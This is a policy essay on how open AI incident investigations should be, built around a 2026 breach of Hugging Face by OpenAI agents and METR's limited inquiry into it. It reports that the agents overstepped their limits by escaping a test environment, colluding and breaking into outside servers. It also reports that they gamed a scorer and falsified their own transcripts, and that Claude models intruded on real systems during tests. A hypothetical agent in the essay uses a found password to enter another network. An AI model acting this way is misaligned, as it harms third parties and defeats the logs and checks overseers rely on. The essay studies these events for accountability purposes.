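The board had published its first two reports when three witnesses assessed it in January 2024, at a hearing of the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs (*The Cyber Safety Review Board*, 2024). Tarah Wheeler, who runs a cybersecurity company, thought the reports were shallow. She said their advice amounted to "patch stuff and use better multifactor authentication", which everybody already knew. If the board investigated a plane crash, she said, it might conclude that the pilot had flown into the ground and should avoid doing so in future. She wanted to know which decisions had gone wrong at each stage before the failure.

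Wheeler blamed the board's structure. If the NTSB worked the same way, she said, the head of the aviation regulator, Boeing's chief pilot and a Delta executive would investigate crashes. She wanted an independent agency with full-time investigators. She argued that this agency should have subpoena power but the existing board should not, because its industry members could use subpoenas against competitors.

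John Miller, of a trade association that represents 80 large technology companies, agreed that subpoenas would create conflicts of interest. His members thought the second review had strayed from a single incident into a general account of hacking groups. They wanted the criteria for choosing cases to be published, and they wanted Congress to keep the information companies gave the board out of public records requests, lawsuits and enforcement actions. Miller suggested that companies would have less reason to take part without such protection.

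Trey Herr of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, was less worried about conflicts of interest. He argued that a board whose members had no possible conflict would be too far removed from the technology to say anything useful. He proposed a core of full-time members, with substitutes to replace anyone who had to stand aside. He also defended subpoenas as an ordinary tool for a body that does not punish anyone.

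The argument was about who should sit on the board, which cases it should choose and how it should get its evidence. Nobody at the hearing asked for the board's deliberations to be public. Wheeler wanted the board to operate openly, but her examples were the appointment of members, the choice of cases and the use of classified information. Because members met in private and published agreed conclusions, outsiders could not tell why the first two reports were mild. Industry members may have softened them, part-time members may have lacked the time to dig deeper, or the causes may have been as simple as the reports described.

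The third report, three months later, was much tougher. It covered a 2023 attack in which hackers used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read the email of senior officials, including the commerce secretary. That September, Microsoft published an explanation of how the hackers had probably got the key. It told the board in November that the explanation was inaccurate, but corrected it publicly only in March 2024, after repeated questions from the board. Heather Adkins of Google, the board's deputy chair, stood aside because Google competes with Microsoft, and Dmitri Alperovitch, a security expert who runs a think tank, took her place.

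Publication seems to have changed Microsoft's behavior. The company tied part of its senior executives' pay to security, and in June 2024 its president, Brad Smith, told a House committee that Microsoft accepted responsibility for every issue in the report. The federal government is one of Microsoft's largest customers and senior officials were among the victims, so a smaller case might have had less effect. Still, working in private and without a subpoena, the board reached a harsh conclusion about a powerful company, as the *Columbia* investigators had with NASA. This counts against the idea that investigators will go easy on a company unless the public can watch them.

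But private deliberation left the board's work easy to lose. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed all members of its advisory committees, including the board's, saying it wanted to stop the misuse of resources. The board was partway through its inquiry into the Salt Typhoon intrusions and had published nothing about them. It had no public docket or transcript that others could use to continue the inquiry. If a president dismissed the NTSB's members halfway through a major inquiry, the evidence already in its docket would remain available.

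The board does not appear to have resumed work. *US Hacked After Trump Fires Cyber Security Board* (Puri, 2026), a newsletter article hostile to the administration, still described it as disbanded in November 2026.

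## How open have AI incident investigations been so far?

AI developers have published a lot about their own incidents, but no investigator appears to have deliberated about one in public. The outsiders who saw the most evidence worked in private and had to agree on terms with the company they were investigating. Members of Congress have asked questions in public, many of which OpenAI has not answered.

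The largest case is the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents got out of a cybersecurity test environment, cooperated with one another and broke into Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, and OpenAI announced on July 21 that its models were responsible.

### What METR asked for

On July 28 METR published a plan for investigating incidents like this one. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wanted independent researchers to lead the investigation of the most serious incidents, or at least review it in depth. The researchers would ask which models took part, what safeguards were active, how the agents reasoned, whether they colluded or deceived people, and whether they would have behaved worse in other circumstances. They would also look for causes, such as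 training runs that had reinforced the behavior, and judge whether the developer's planned fixes would work. METR thought a full investigation could take weeks or months, but a narrower one could give the public basic facts sooner.

The next day, METR and OpenAI agreed on a narrower inquiry. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on August 26, describes the terms. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI's offices with seven questions to answer. Six resembled questions in METR's plan. OpenAI requested the seventh, whether the design of the test had contributed to the agents' behavior.

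OpenAI limited the investigation to June 26 through July 13, and nearly all the transcripts the investigators read were from July 7 or later. OpenAI said it chose the end date because the attack on Hugging Face had stopped by then, and METR's evidence supported that. Its reason for the start date was outside the investigation's scope. OpenAI had already said publicly that agents had been communicating without permission during training since May, and that they continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after July 13. The investigators could not examine either activity. They also could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned fixes.

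| What METR's plan called for | What the investigators got from OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run all the models involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts | About 1,300, most with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None, because the origins of the behavior in training were out of scope |
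| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site |

OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the research model after the incident, so even its own researchers could not use it. That may have been a sensible precaution, but it prevented the investigators from rerunning the model under different conditions, which would have been the best way to choose between competing explanations of what it did.

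METR needed OpenAI's permission much more than its free computing credits. METR took no payment from OpenAI and used credits worth about $400,000, while METR's *Updates* page records about $71 million in new funding commitments in the six months to August.

### Three visits and two private drafts

The original plan was for two days on site. The investigators then gave OpenAI a private report that raised questions about how the company had put the data together, and OpenAI invited them back for two more days. Their second report pointed out that the data were incomplete, and OpenAI invited them back again and gave them more data. They started with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion, and ended with material from the vast majority of the agents involved.

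Working in private also gave the investigators time to correct mistakes. They thought a recurring word in the agents' messages referred to a project stage, and learned only on the third visit that it was an agent's name. The transcripts were so long that they had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, one of which left a large amount of data out of an early chart. If the investigators had debated their findings on camera after the first two days, the discussion would have included some errors. METR still reported these mistakes in the published version.

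METR also disclosed a more serious weakness. The AI agents that analyzed the transcripts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the incident. METR found that the analyzing agents tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about, and it could not rule out that the analyzing agents had lied.

OpenAI may have been more willing to share additional data because the early criticism of its data stayed between the two organizations. Public criticism might have produced the data sooner, or it might have ended the visits after two days, and we can't tell which from one case.

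The public has not seen METR's drafts. OpenAI commented on the text, and in response METR made corrections and changed the text's "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone." Readers cannot tell which passages changed or how much. When the NTSB adopted its probable cause for the midair collision near Washington, viewers could compare the staff's version with the final one. METR could allow a similar comparison without an open meeting by publishing its earlier drafts alongside OpenAI's comments.

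### What OpenAI could remove

OpenAI agreed at the start that METR could publish a general description of the inquiry's scope and terms, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. The private report quoted more than 100 excerpts from the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI limited the published version to 30, citing intellectual property, and METR paraphrased some of the rest. OpenAI also removed some figures, part of one agent's name and some context about how it had trained and used the research model.

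The report opens with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI's redactions removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. This is more useful than silence, because readers learn that something is missing and roughly what it concerns, but they still have to take METR's word for how much it mattered. The missing context about training also bears on where the behavior came from, which METR's July plan treated as the central question.

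In METR's inquiry, the company under investigation decided which details to keep private. A board under the Sunshine Act would probably have kept the same details private, as trade secrets, but it would have made that decision itself.

OpenAI had some reason to be careful about what outsiders took away. On August 31 METR announced that earlier in the year attackers had stolen one of its keys for using publicly available models and had later probed its systems. METR believed they had reached nothing sensitive. Any official AI board would also be an attractive target, and companies would probably cite that risk when asking it to hold less of their data.

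### A fear of not being invited back

In a footnote, METR said that its work depends on good relationships with AI companies. It said the investigators had been "consciously aware" that their report might discourage developers from bringing in outsiders after future incidents, and that this had affected "judgment calls" as they drafted, edited and agreed on redactions. They stood by their substantive claims and conclusions. METR also said that OpenAI had been very forthcoming and that the exercise set an excellent precedent for independent investigations.

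The investigators feared that they, or others like them, would lose access to the next incident, and this affected what they wrote. OpenAI controlled that access. This chilling effect differs from the two common claims about candor, which are that people fear lawsuits or fear looking foolish in front of an audience. Neither fear was present here.

Deliberating in public would not have removed that fear and might have increased it, because OpenAI and other developers would have heard the investigators consider how far to criticize OpenAI. Legal authority to demand evidence would remove most of the fear. The Cyber Safety Review Board criticized Microsoft harshly without such authority, but it had the government's backing. METR had no comparable leverage over OpenAI.

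It is unclear from the footnote which judgment calls changed, or in which direction. METR may only have chosen gentler adjectives, or it may have left out a point that a reader would have wanted. An account of OpenAI's requests and METR's response to each would settle this better than watching the three investigators talk.

Cotra, one of the three, has since argued in a personal capacity for more openness about evidence. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worried that people were discussing how outsiders should audit AI companies before the science needed for those audits was settled. Without agreed ways to measure whether a model might resist human control, auditors rely largely on private judgment, and others cannot build standards on their verdicts. Much the same applies to incident investigations. Few people have investigated an incident involving hundreds of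 cooperating agents, so other researchers would learn more from the evidence than from METR's conclusions alone.

### Can an inquiry on these terms be independent?

Two Democrats in Congress criticized the arrangement within two weeks. Representative Greg Casar (2026) of Texas wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on September 2 that giving "hand-picked investigators six days of supervised access" did not amount to releasing the logs. He objected that the investigators had not seen everything the models wrote and could not examine what happened before June 26 or after July 13.

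A week later, Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) of Connecticut cited a *New York Times* report that OpenAI had dictated the terms and given the auditors only one week of data, and he asked whether the company had refused them anything. He also pointed out that other researchers had since found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website, apparently left by OpenAI's agents over several weeks. By his account, the researchers thought OpenAI had known about the site by June. If so, the company set the limits of an outside inquiry while knowing of related activity beyond them.

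Some critics go further and think no other industry would call such a report independent. The company could cut the text, and only the company would decide whether to invite the investigators back. Forensic firms that investigate data breaches work under tighter control than METR did, but they don't usually offer their findings to the public as a check on the client.

In METR's defense, its candor about the terms made much of this criticism possible. Casar's letter relied on the published report for the dates, the six days and METR's warning about errors in its AI-assisted analysis. But although readers learned that nobody outside OpenAI had examined its systems after July 13, they still did not know what had happened there.

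Public deliberations would have done little to satisfy either critic. Both wanted investigators to see more, and Casar also wanted the logs published. Even in public, the three investigators would have had the same 1,300 transcripts and none from the weeks that OpenAI had excluded.

### Letters, a hearing and a lawsuit

Congress, prosecutors and the courts could ask questions without OpenAI's permission. But they had no mandatory report to the state to start from, because the breach had not triggered California's reporting law.

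Casar had first written to OpenAI on August 10. The company replied three weeks later, mainly pointing him to already public material, including its presentation at the Black Hat security conference and METR's report. Casar called the reply insufficient and listed the questions still open, including how often OpenAI's models had reached the internet without permission, whether the company had told any government agency about the incident, and what had become of the credentials and data the agents took. He also asked for the exact prompt, which METR had described but not published. Casar and Blumenthal belonged to the minority party in their chambers, so they could not compel answers by themselves.

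On September 30 a Senate homeland security subcommittee held a hearing on rogue AI agents. Its chairman, Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, invited Altman, who declined to appear (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). The senators heard from Chris Painter, the president of METR; Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing organization Apollo Research; a law professor; a former OpenAI researcher; and an industrial security executive.

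METR also posted the written version, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026). It was useful for senators to question someone from the organization that had seen the evidence. But Painter was not one of the three people who had worked at OpenAI, and Liu reports that Painter mostly repeated METR's published August findings when discussing the breach itself. The senators spent much of their time on whether stricter rules would help China and whether developers should pay for the damage their agents cause.

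Liability affects how openly companies deal with investigators. Hawley's position was "if you break it, you pay for it," and law professor Paul Ohm urged Congress to consider strict liability, which does not require proof of fault, when agents cause death, injury or damage to critical infrastructure. If Congress passed such a law, a developer would have more to lose from every document it gave an investigation board. The board would need stronger powers to get the documents, or a rule like the one that keeps the NTSB's conclusions out of damages suits.

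The hearing shows that speaking freely in public is of limited use without evidence. Senators could ask whatever they liked but had no access to OpenAI's logs or staff. METR had the logs but could not publish everything it had read. The hearing was also not the kind of deliberation an investigation board does, because nobody there was trying to agree on a cause.

Hobbhahn gave the senators another reason to settle the rules on evidence soon. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked him how far AI systems were from communicating in ways people could no longer clearly interpret. Hobbhahn answered, "Minus 12 months." Researchers had already seen one OpenAI model reason partly in non-English language they could not fully understand. If that becomes common, outsiders will learn less from published raw logs, and board members will depend more on whoever interprets the logs for them.

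Law enforcement is less open than Congress. Hugging Face contacted the FBI before OpenAI realized its models were responsible. Prosecutors usually keep an investigation secret unless they bring a case, so the public may never learn what the FBI or any state attorney general found.

The day before the hearing, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit, sued OpenAI in California, alleging that it had broken the state's computer-access law. The group is seeking a court order barring OpenAI and its agents from accessing other people's systems without permission, not damages. OpenAI called the suit completely without merit but acknowledged that the breach was serious. If the case goes ahead, the court could order OpenAI to hand over documents that members of Congress have failed to get, although the court might keep them confidential. OpenAI's lawyers also have a new reason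 to watch what employees write down about the incident, as lawyers do after data breaches.

### Anthropic's incidents

OpenAI's public announcement warned the victims and also led its competitor Anthropic to examine its own records. After searching roughly 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic reported on July 30, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, that its Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organizations during security tests.

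Anthropic published a fuller assessment on September 9 that changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it had treated them as mostly operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. After rerunning parts of the transcripts with altered evidence, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that favored carrying on. It said it should have avoided making "such strong claims" about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote. Anthropic had published its first explanation quickly, and correcting it in public is hard for people who expect to be judged on consistency.

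In August, while preparing transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic staff found a fourth incident that the company's first search had missed. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity. Preparing for an outside investigator had turned up new evidence before that investigator reported anything, much as members of the Federal Reserve's committee brought more data once they knew that others would read the transcripts.

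Anthropic published the complete transcript of the incident that worried it most, so that others could do their own analysis. OpenAI had limited METR to 30 raw excerpts from more than a thousand transcripts. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic's incidents each involved a single model working alone and the whole record was much smaller. Still, Anthropic's release suggests that a developer can publish at least some raw reasoning from a serious incident.

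The September assessment also announced an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents. METR would have wide access, including to transcripts from outside the incident periods, and Anthropic's employees could share confidential information with it. The initial agreement was for eight weeks, with an option to extend, and Anthropic said it intended to give METR as much time as METR thought necessary. These terms addressed several complaints about the OpenAI inquiry, and the public knew them before the results.

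No report seems to have followed yet. If the eight weeks began when Anthropic announced the agreement, they ended in early November. On December 5 METR's home page featured its August report on OpenAI but no report on the Anthropic incidents. METR may have extended the work. A public agency would normally have to explain a long delay to the legislature that funds it, but METR and Anthropic have no such duty.

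METR has published other reviews of Anthropic's work, and its terms for publication have varied.

| Subject of the review | Published | What the company could do to the text | What METR told readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | August 26 | Redact any non-public information | Nothing important was missing except where the report noted it |
| Misalignment, in Anthropic's risk report | October 20 | Redact any part or veto publication | Anthropic made no redactions |
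| Automated AI research, in Anthropic's risk report | November 5 | Redact any non-public information | The review described every redaction important to METR's conclusions |

The October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the company's risk report. The review's three contributors had started under older terms and expected different ones in future. Anthropic did not use its veto, but even an unused veto can affect a text, because reviewers know about it while they write.

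*Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported in October that Anthropic had given METR researchers the kind of access to internal systems that its employees have. In a high-access assessment that November, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models available in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. METR disagreed publicly even though Anthropic controlled its access and could redact the text.

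Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that evaluators need employee-level access throughout a model's development, because testing the finished model could not have caught the behavior behind the Hugging Face breach. Apollo has an interest in the outcome, since it is moving towards this kind of work. The argument is still a good one for incident investigators, who also need to know what happened months before the harm. But this access would make it harder for them to deliberate in public, because they would have to check almost every sentence in an open meeting for something they had promised to protect.

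### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety team: Tomek Korbak, who had been METR's technical contact for the Hugging Face inquiry; Mikita Balesni, who had also worked on OpenAI's investigation of the incident; and Jasmine Wang, a program manager. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), the company first said that they had mishandled sensitive information and broken the trust essential to its work.

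The three published a four-page letter on October 8. They denied wrongdoing in their contacts with METR and denied leaking concerns to a news site about the monitoring of OpenAI's newest model. They wrote that the way OpenAI had handled and described the dismissals was making remaining staff "afraid to speak." They also worried that the company would use the case to end its work with METR or give outside auditors much less access.

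The three researchers gave different accounts of why OpenAI fired them. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, in person and not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, although "talking to METR was my job." Wang said the company had accused her of reading an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her the access for recruiting and that she had asked the IT department to remove it. Balesni believed that OpenAI had dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reported for the Associated Press that the letter said Balesni had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

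OpenAI rejected this account. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes the company as saying that a thorough investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information." OpenAI told Fortune that there had been a pattern of misconduct, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or Hugging Face. It said the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out, but it gave no details of what each person had done. An employer may have good legal reasons for withholding them, but outsiders cannot tell from the public record which side is right.

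The dismissals could discourage other employees from speaking to investigators even if OpenAI's account is accurate. An engineer at the company knows that the person who dealt with METR lost his job, that he says he lost it over those dealings, and that he has not received a written explanation. Without clear rules about what staff may tell investigators, the safest course for that engineer is to say less. That would limit what investigators can learn, since METR's investigators relied on what OpenAI's researchers chose to explain.

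None of this concerns how investigators deliberate. If METR's team had debated its conclusions in public, Korbak would still have been unsure what he was allowed to tell it. A public record of interviews, like the one the NTSB keeps, might have protected him by showing exactly what he had said, or it might have given OpenAI more to object to. Congress could protect employees more reliably by barring companies from punishing them for answering an official investigator. Anthropic's agreement with METR addresses part of the problem by letting staff share confidential information, but it is still a private promise by their employer.

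OpenAI's cooperation with METR does not seem to have ended immediately. On October 22, about three weeks after the dismissals became public, METR published the results of a test of OpenAI's internal system for monitoring its agents. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks testing the system and found several new vulnerabilities. They may have finished before the dismissals, so the publication is only weak evidence that access continued afterward.

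## Which stages of an AI investigation should be open, and when?

An AI incident board should announce a serious incident within days, question the main witnesses in public, and publish its reasons, votes and dissents with its final report. Deliberating in public would probably add less than any of these steps. It would also be harder for an AI board than it is for the NTSB, because a frank discussion of why an AI agent misbehaved will often touch on an unrepaired flaw or a company's training methods.

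### What sets AI incidents apart

AI agents write down much of their reasoning, whereas no flight recorder captures what a pilot was thinking. For its inquiry into the Hugging Face breach, METR had more than 70,000 messages and files that about 1,200 agents had posted on a message board they were not supposed to have. Investigators did not need an employee to remember or admit to any of this.

Logs can still mislead. The same agents had worked out how to falsify their own transcripts so that they appeared to run one command while running another. METR found small falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, but a falsified log can also fool an investigator. One remedy is to compare records from both sides of a breach. Hugging Face's own analysis gave investigators an account that did not come from OpenAI. It counted about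 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder.

Companies also have to keep the logs long enough. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, drew on 23 experts to work out what a report on a compromised agent should contain. They note that the EU AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months but does not list which details to record, such as what an agent wrote to its memory or which tasks it handed to other agents. An attacker who corrupts an agent's memory a little at a time could go unnoticed for longer than six months. Investigators also still need people to talk, because no log will show why a manager put off a repair.

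De-identification works for NASA's aviation reports because thousands of crews fly similar routes in similar aircraft, but only a handful of companies train the most advanced AI models. If five companies could have filed a report, a reader with no other information has a one in five chance of guessing which one did. A detail or two, such as the month or the tool the agent used, will often identify the company. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that a rare category of incident can identify whoever reported it. Individual engineers are easier to hide from the public than from their employer, who will know which member of a small team spoke to investigators. A law against retaliation would protect them better than removing their names.

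Publication can also help attackers or reveal trade secrets, and companies have a reason to exaggerate both risks. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study of how to halt AI agents, argues that a company should not be able to escape scrutiny just by labeling material sensitive. Someone outside the company therefore has to decide whether the label is right.

Finally, how open an investigation can be depends heavily on whether the board can compel evidence. Invited investigators have to accept the company's terms, as METR did on redactions, but a board with subpoena power can order a company to hand over its logs without promising secrecy. Explanations will be harder to get than logs, because an engineer under subpoena can answer every question truthfully without volunteering anything.

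### Separating reports from lawsuits

Fear of lawsuits has kept many findings about data breaches out of writing, and AI developers' lawyers have the same incentives. Several proposals would therefore separate reporting from liability. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a study of how to govern AI models once they are in use, draws this lesson from aviation, where operators, regulators and investigators are also separate bodies. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a 2024 proposal from the think tank IAPS, suggested safe harbors to protect developers from liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme. It also suggested penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting, which independent auditors could help detect.

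*The Law of Stop* describes a state law that partly protects companies that volunteer for outside checks on their AI. The state cannot use evidence from the checks to punish a company, but people suing over certain injuries or property damage can use it in court. The NTSB's protection, which limits the use of evidence in damages suits but not by regulators, would probably do more to encourage candor if Congress made developers pay for whatever their agents damage.

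Protecting what people tell investigators could make it harder for victims to win compensation. A narrow rule would limit that harm by leaving the logs unprotected, so a hospital could still use them to show that an agent had shut down its systems. Proving that managers had been careless would be harder without the statements. Strict liability would remove that difficulty because victims would not have to prove fault. Developers would then have less reason to fear an engineer telling investigators about an ignored warning, though more reason to fear logs that tie an agent to the damage.

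### What to publish, and when

The first public notice of an incident should not depend on the company. A commentary in Fortune (2026) pointed out that people learned of the summer's breaches only because the companies chose to disclose them, and that no independent institution would otherwise have found them. CSET wants members of the public to be able to report incidents too, which would give a board another source. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes a private body that would judge how well AI companies are controlled and issue an emergency statement whenever somebody reports an incident.

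An early notice should stick to what happened, who was harmed and whether the danger continues. Causes take longer to establish, and first explanations are often wrong. According to The Decoder, OpenAI took at least a week to realize that its own models had hacked Hugging Face. Early reports said the agents wanted to steal the answers to their test. A month later, METR concluded that they had mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it. Anthropic also had to revise its first explanation of its own incidents. An official board that announced a cause in the first week would find it awkward to correct itself later.

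A public hearing is most useful after private interviews, when investigators know what to ask, and before the members begin deliberating. Toh (2026) advised the government to evaluate systemic failures with the aim of meaningful regulation, in *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*, written for the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute. A hearing can serve that aim by putting managers' decisions on the record along with the agent's behavior, and legislators can then cite the sworn testimony when they write rules.

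The company should see the draft findings, if only to correct mistakes. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) makes proposals for private bodies that would check AI companies' systems, and these would also suit a government board. Companies would either fix the problems found or explain why they disagree, and a panel of specialists would consider technical disputes. The company under review and the body that oversees the checkers would get the full report, while a developer and a business using its model would each get the findings relevant to their own systems. An incident board would also need a public version. It should publish the company's objections next to its report, so that readers can see what the company disputed and whether the text changed.

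Follow-up should be public from the start, or the lessons of an investigation may go unreported. EU law, for example, requires providers to investigate incidents, but Gardhouse and colleagues found no specific requirement that providers of AI systems report what they learned.

### Five ways to deliberate

The points made so far are compatible with either open or closed deliberation. The table compares five designs. The NTSB's arrangement falls between the first two. The entries are judgments based on how openness has affected other bodies, since nobody has tried any of these designs on an AI incident.

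| Design | Members' preparation | Members' candor | Witnesses' candor | Displacement | Security | Public trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully open meetings | Strong | Weakest | At risk if members repeat interviews | High | Weakest | High if members really debate |
| Open hearings and a public final vote | Strong for the hearing | Fairly high | Lower on the witness stand, unless private interviews come first | Low | Good, with planned questions | Fairly high |
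| Closed deliberation with published reasons, votes and dissents | Moderate | High | High | Low | Strong | Depends on how full the reasons are |
| Transcripts after a fixed delay | Strong | Reduced | Fairly high | Moderate | Good until the recordings leak | Arrives late |
| Closed deliberation with an independent observer | Moderate | Fairly high | High | Low, unless members avoid the observer | Strong | Depends on who the observer is |

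**Fully open meetings.** Both opponents and defenders can cite the NTSB's meeting on the Washington collision, because members had already negotiated the probable cause one to one but changed several other findings on camera. Security is a more serious difficulty for an AI board, since a member who accidentally reveals how an agent got past a control cannot take it back. The board could broadcast with an hour's delay and have a security officer cut dangerous remarks. But members who have to watch every sentence may also keep quiet about harmless doubts.

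**Hearings and the final vote should be public.** A hearing commits a company to one account under oath, even though lawyers will coach the witnesses. It would probably have made Microsoft correct its mistaken explanation of the 2023 email breach sooner. The investigators may have settled the final vote in private beforehand.

If a board deliberates in private and then publishes its reasons, votes and dissents, readers cannot tell whether those reasons are the ones that persuaded the members, or whether the majority softened a finding to win a vote. The same is true of appeal courts, where judges confer in private and then publish signed opinions and dissents, though lawyers can still test whether the reasoning holds up. Publishing the staff's draft as well would reveal late changes, but not who asked for them.

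**Transcripts after a fixed delay.** Board members would become less candid immediately, while the benefits would come years later. Members of the Federal Reserve's committee voiced less disagreement even with a five-year delay, although the newest study estimates that their recommendations improved. Transcripts could also be stolen before their release, and foreign intelligence services would want recordings of experts discussing flaws in AI systems. Supporters can reply that the same thieves would want the board's emails and drafts, which exist under every design, and that transcripts would be especially valuable in a young field because later investigators could learn where the first ones went wrong.

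**Closed deliberation with an independent observer.** One outsider cannot stand in for the public, and an observer who hopes to be reappointed may go easy on the board, much as METR's investigators worried about future invitations. To prevent this, somebody other than the board should choose the observer for a single term, and the law should guarantee the observer's right to publish. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed similar terms for independent evaluators working inside AI companies, according to *The Law of Stop*. The observer could report whether members had considered the evidence against their conclusion and whether anyone had pressured them, without giving an opinion on the incident's cause. There seems to be no research on how freely people speak in front of such an observer.

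A board could combine the second and third designs by questioning witnesses in public, deliberating in private and publishing its reasons, votes and dissents. That would keep most of the preparation and trust that open hearings bring without asking members to deliberate publicly about security flaws. Senator Markey's board would need an exception to the Sunshine Act, like the NTSB's, to deliberate in private.

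### One incident under three designs

Suppose Congress has created a five-member board, and Corvane, a fictional AI developer, has an accident. On February 26, 2028, a Corvane agent that is testing software updates cannot finish its task because a server is down. It finds a password that another agent left in a shared file store, uses it to get into a delivery company's network and restarts the scheduling system. Forty hospitals miss deliveries for two days, but nobody dies. Corvane notifies the board on March 1, which is day 0.

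Investigators eventually establish three facts. The file store's default setting lets agents read one another's files, and other developers use the same product. Corvane's training had rewarded agents for finishing tasks after their tools failed. In January, an engineer had warned a manager about the file store, and the manager had postponed the repair to meet a release date. Investigators can learn the first two facts from the logs, but only witnesses can explain the third.

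Under all three designs, the board names Corvane in a public notice and confidentially warns other developers to check the file store. The maker repairs the store on day 40, and the board publishes the details 30 days later. The final report is due within a year.

| Date | Design | What the public knows | What Corvane knows | What other developers know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 10 (March 11, 2028) | All three | A Corvane agent disrupted deliveries to 40 hospitals. The cause is unknown. | What its own logs contain, and what the board has ordered it to preserve | That they should change the file store's setting |
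| Day 90 (May 30, 2028) | Fully open meetings | How the file store failed, and that two members doubt it is the whole explanation | Which members doubt it, in time to prepare a reply | The same as the public |
| Day 90 | Open hearing and public final vote | How the file store failed, and sworn testimony about the January warning | The same, plus what its lawyers learned while preparing witnesses | The same as the public |
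| Day 90 | Closed deliberation with published reasons | How the file store failed, but nothing about the warning | What its staff choose to say about their interviews | The same as the public, plus a confidential briefing on the training problem |
| Day 365 (March 1, 2029) | Fully open meetings | The report, a 3–2 vote and a recording of the debate | The same, and how each member argues | The main lessons, with little on training because members avoided it on air |
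| Day 365 | Open hearing and public final vote | The report, the testimony and a 3–2 vote, with a short statement from each member | The same, plus the draft it commented on | The same as the public |
| Day 365 | Closed deliberation with published reasons | The report, a 3–2 vote and a written dissent | The same, plus the draft it commented on | The same as the public, plus a confidential technical annex |

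On day 10, the choice of design makes no difference because the members have not begun to deliberate. Other developers most need the warning about the file store at this point, and how soon they get it depends on how quickly Corvane has to notify the board and how quickly the board passes the news on. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own association, makes a similar point in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), which stresses getting usable information to the right people in time.

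The designs differ most on day 90. An open hearing has made the January warning public and required the manager to explain the delay under oath. But the engineer had to describe the warning in front of Corvane's lawyers, and might have said more in private. The board can reduce that loss by first interviewing the engineer privately, then asking at the hearing only about what the documents confirm. Under fully open meetings, Corvane knows nine months before the report which board members it needs to persuade.

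The 3–2 vote matters to other developers. Suppose the majority blames the file store and the minority blames the training. Developers who read only the majority's conclusion might change one setting and stop there. By reading the dissent too, they would learn that two of the five members think the developers' own agents may do the same thing through some other gap. All three designs make the split public, but a report that gave only an agreed conclusion, as the Cyber Safety Review Board's did, would hide it.

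### Limits on secrecy

All of these designs except the first let a board hide its own mistakes along with a company's secrets. Ezell and colleagues warn that accountability becomes crucial when only a few people can see the full details of an incident. None of the published proposals for an AI board seems to specify what that accountability would involve.

A public log of everything withheld would be a good start. In a September 2026 letter, Senator Hawley accused OpenAI of having "redacted many important details" about the Hugging Face incident, according to the Deccan Chronicle, an Indian newspaper. METR had said that the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions beyond what its report noted. Both could be right, since Hawley may have meant other documents or may care about other questions. Without a list of the redactions, readers cannot tell whether the two disagree.

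The log can describe each item without revealing its contents. The board's log might look like this when the board publishes its report on Corvane.

| What the board withheld | Reason | Who asked | When it will be released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six pages on training rewards | Trade secret | Corvane | March 2031 |
| Two pages on a second way into the delivery company's network | Unrepaired flaw | The delivery company | 30 days after the repair, and no later than March 2030 |
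| 212 of 3,400 agent transcripts | Hospital patients' details | Two hospitals | June 2029, with the details removed |
| Names of nine engineers | Risk of retaliation | The board's staff | Never |

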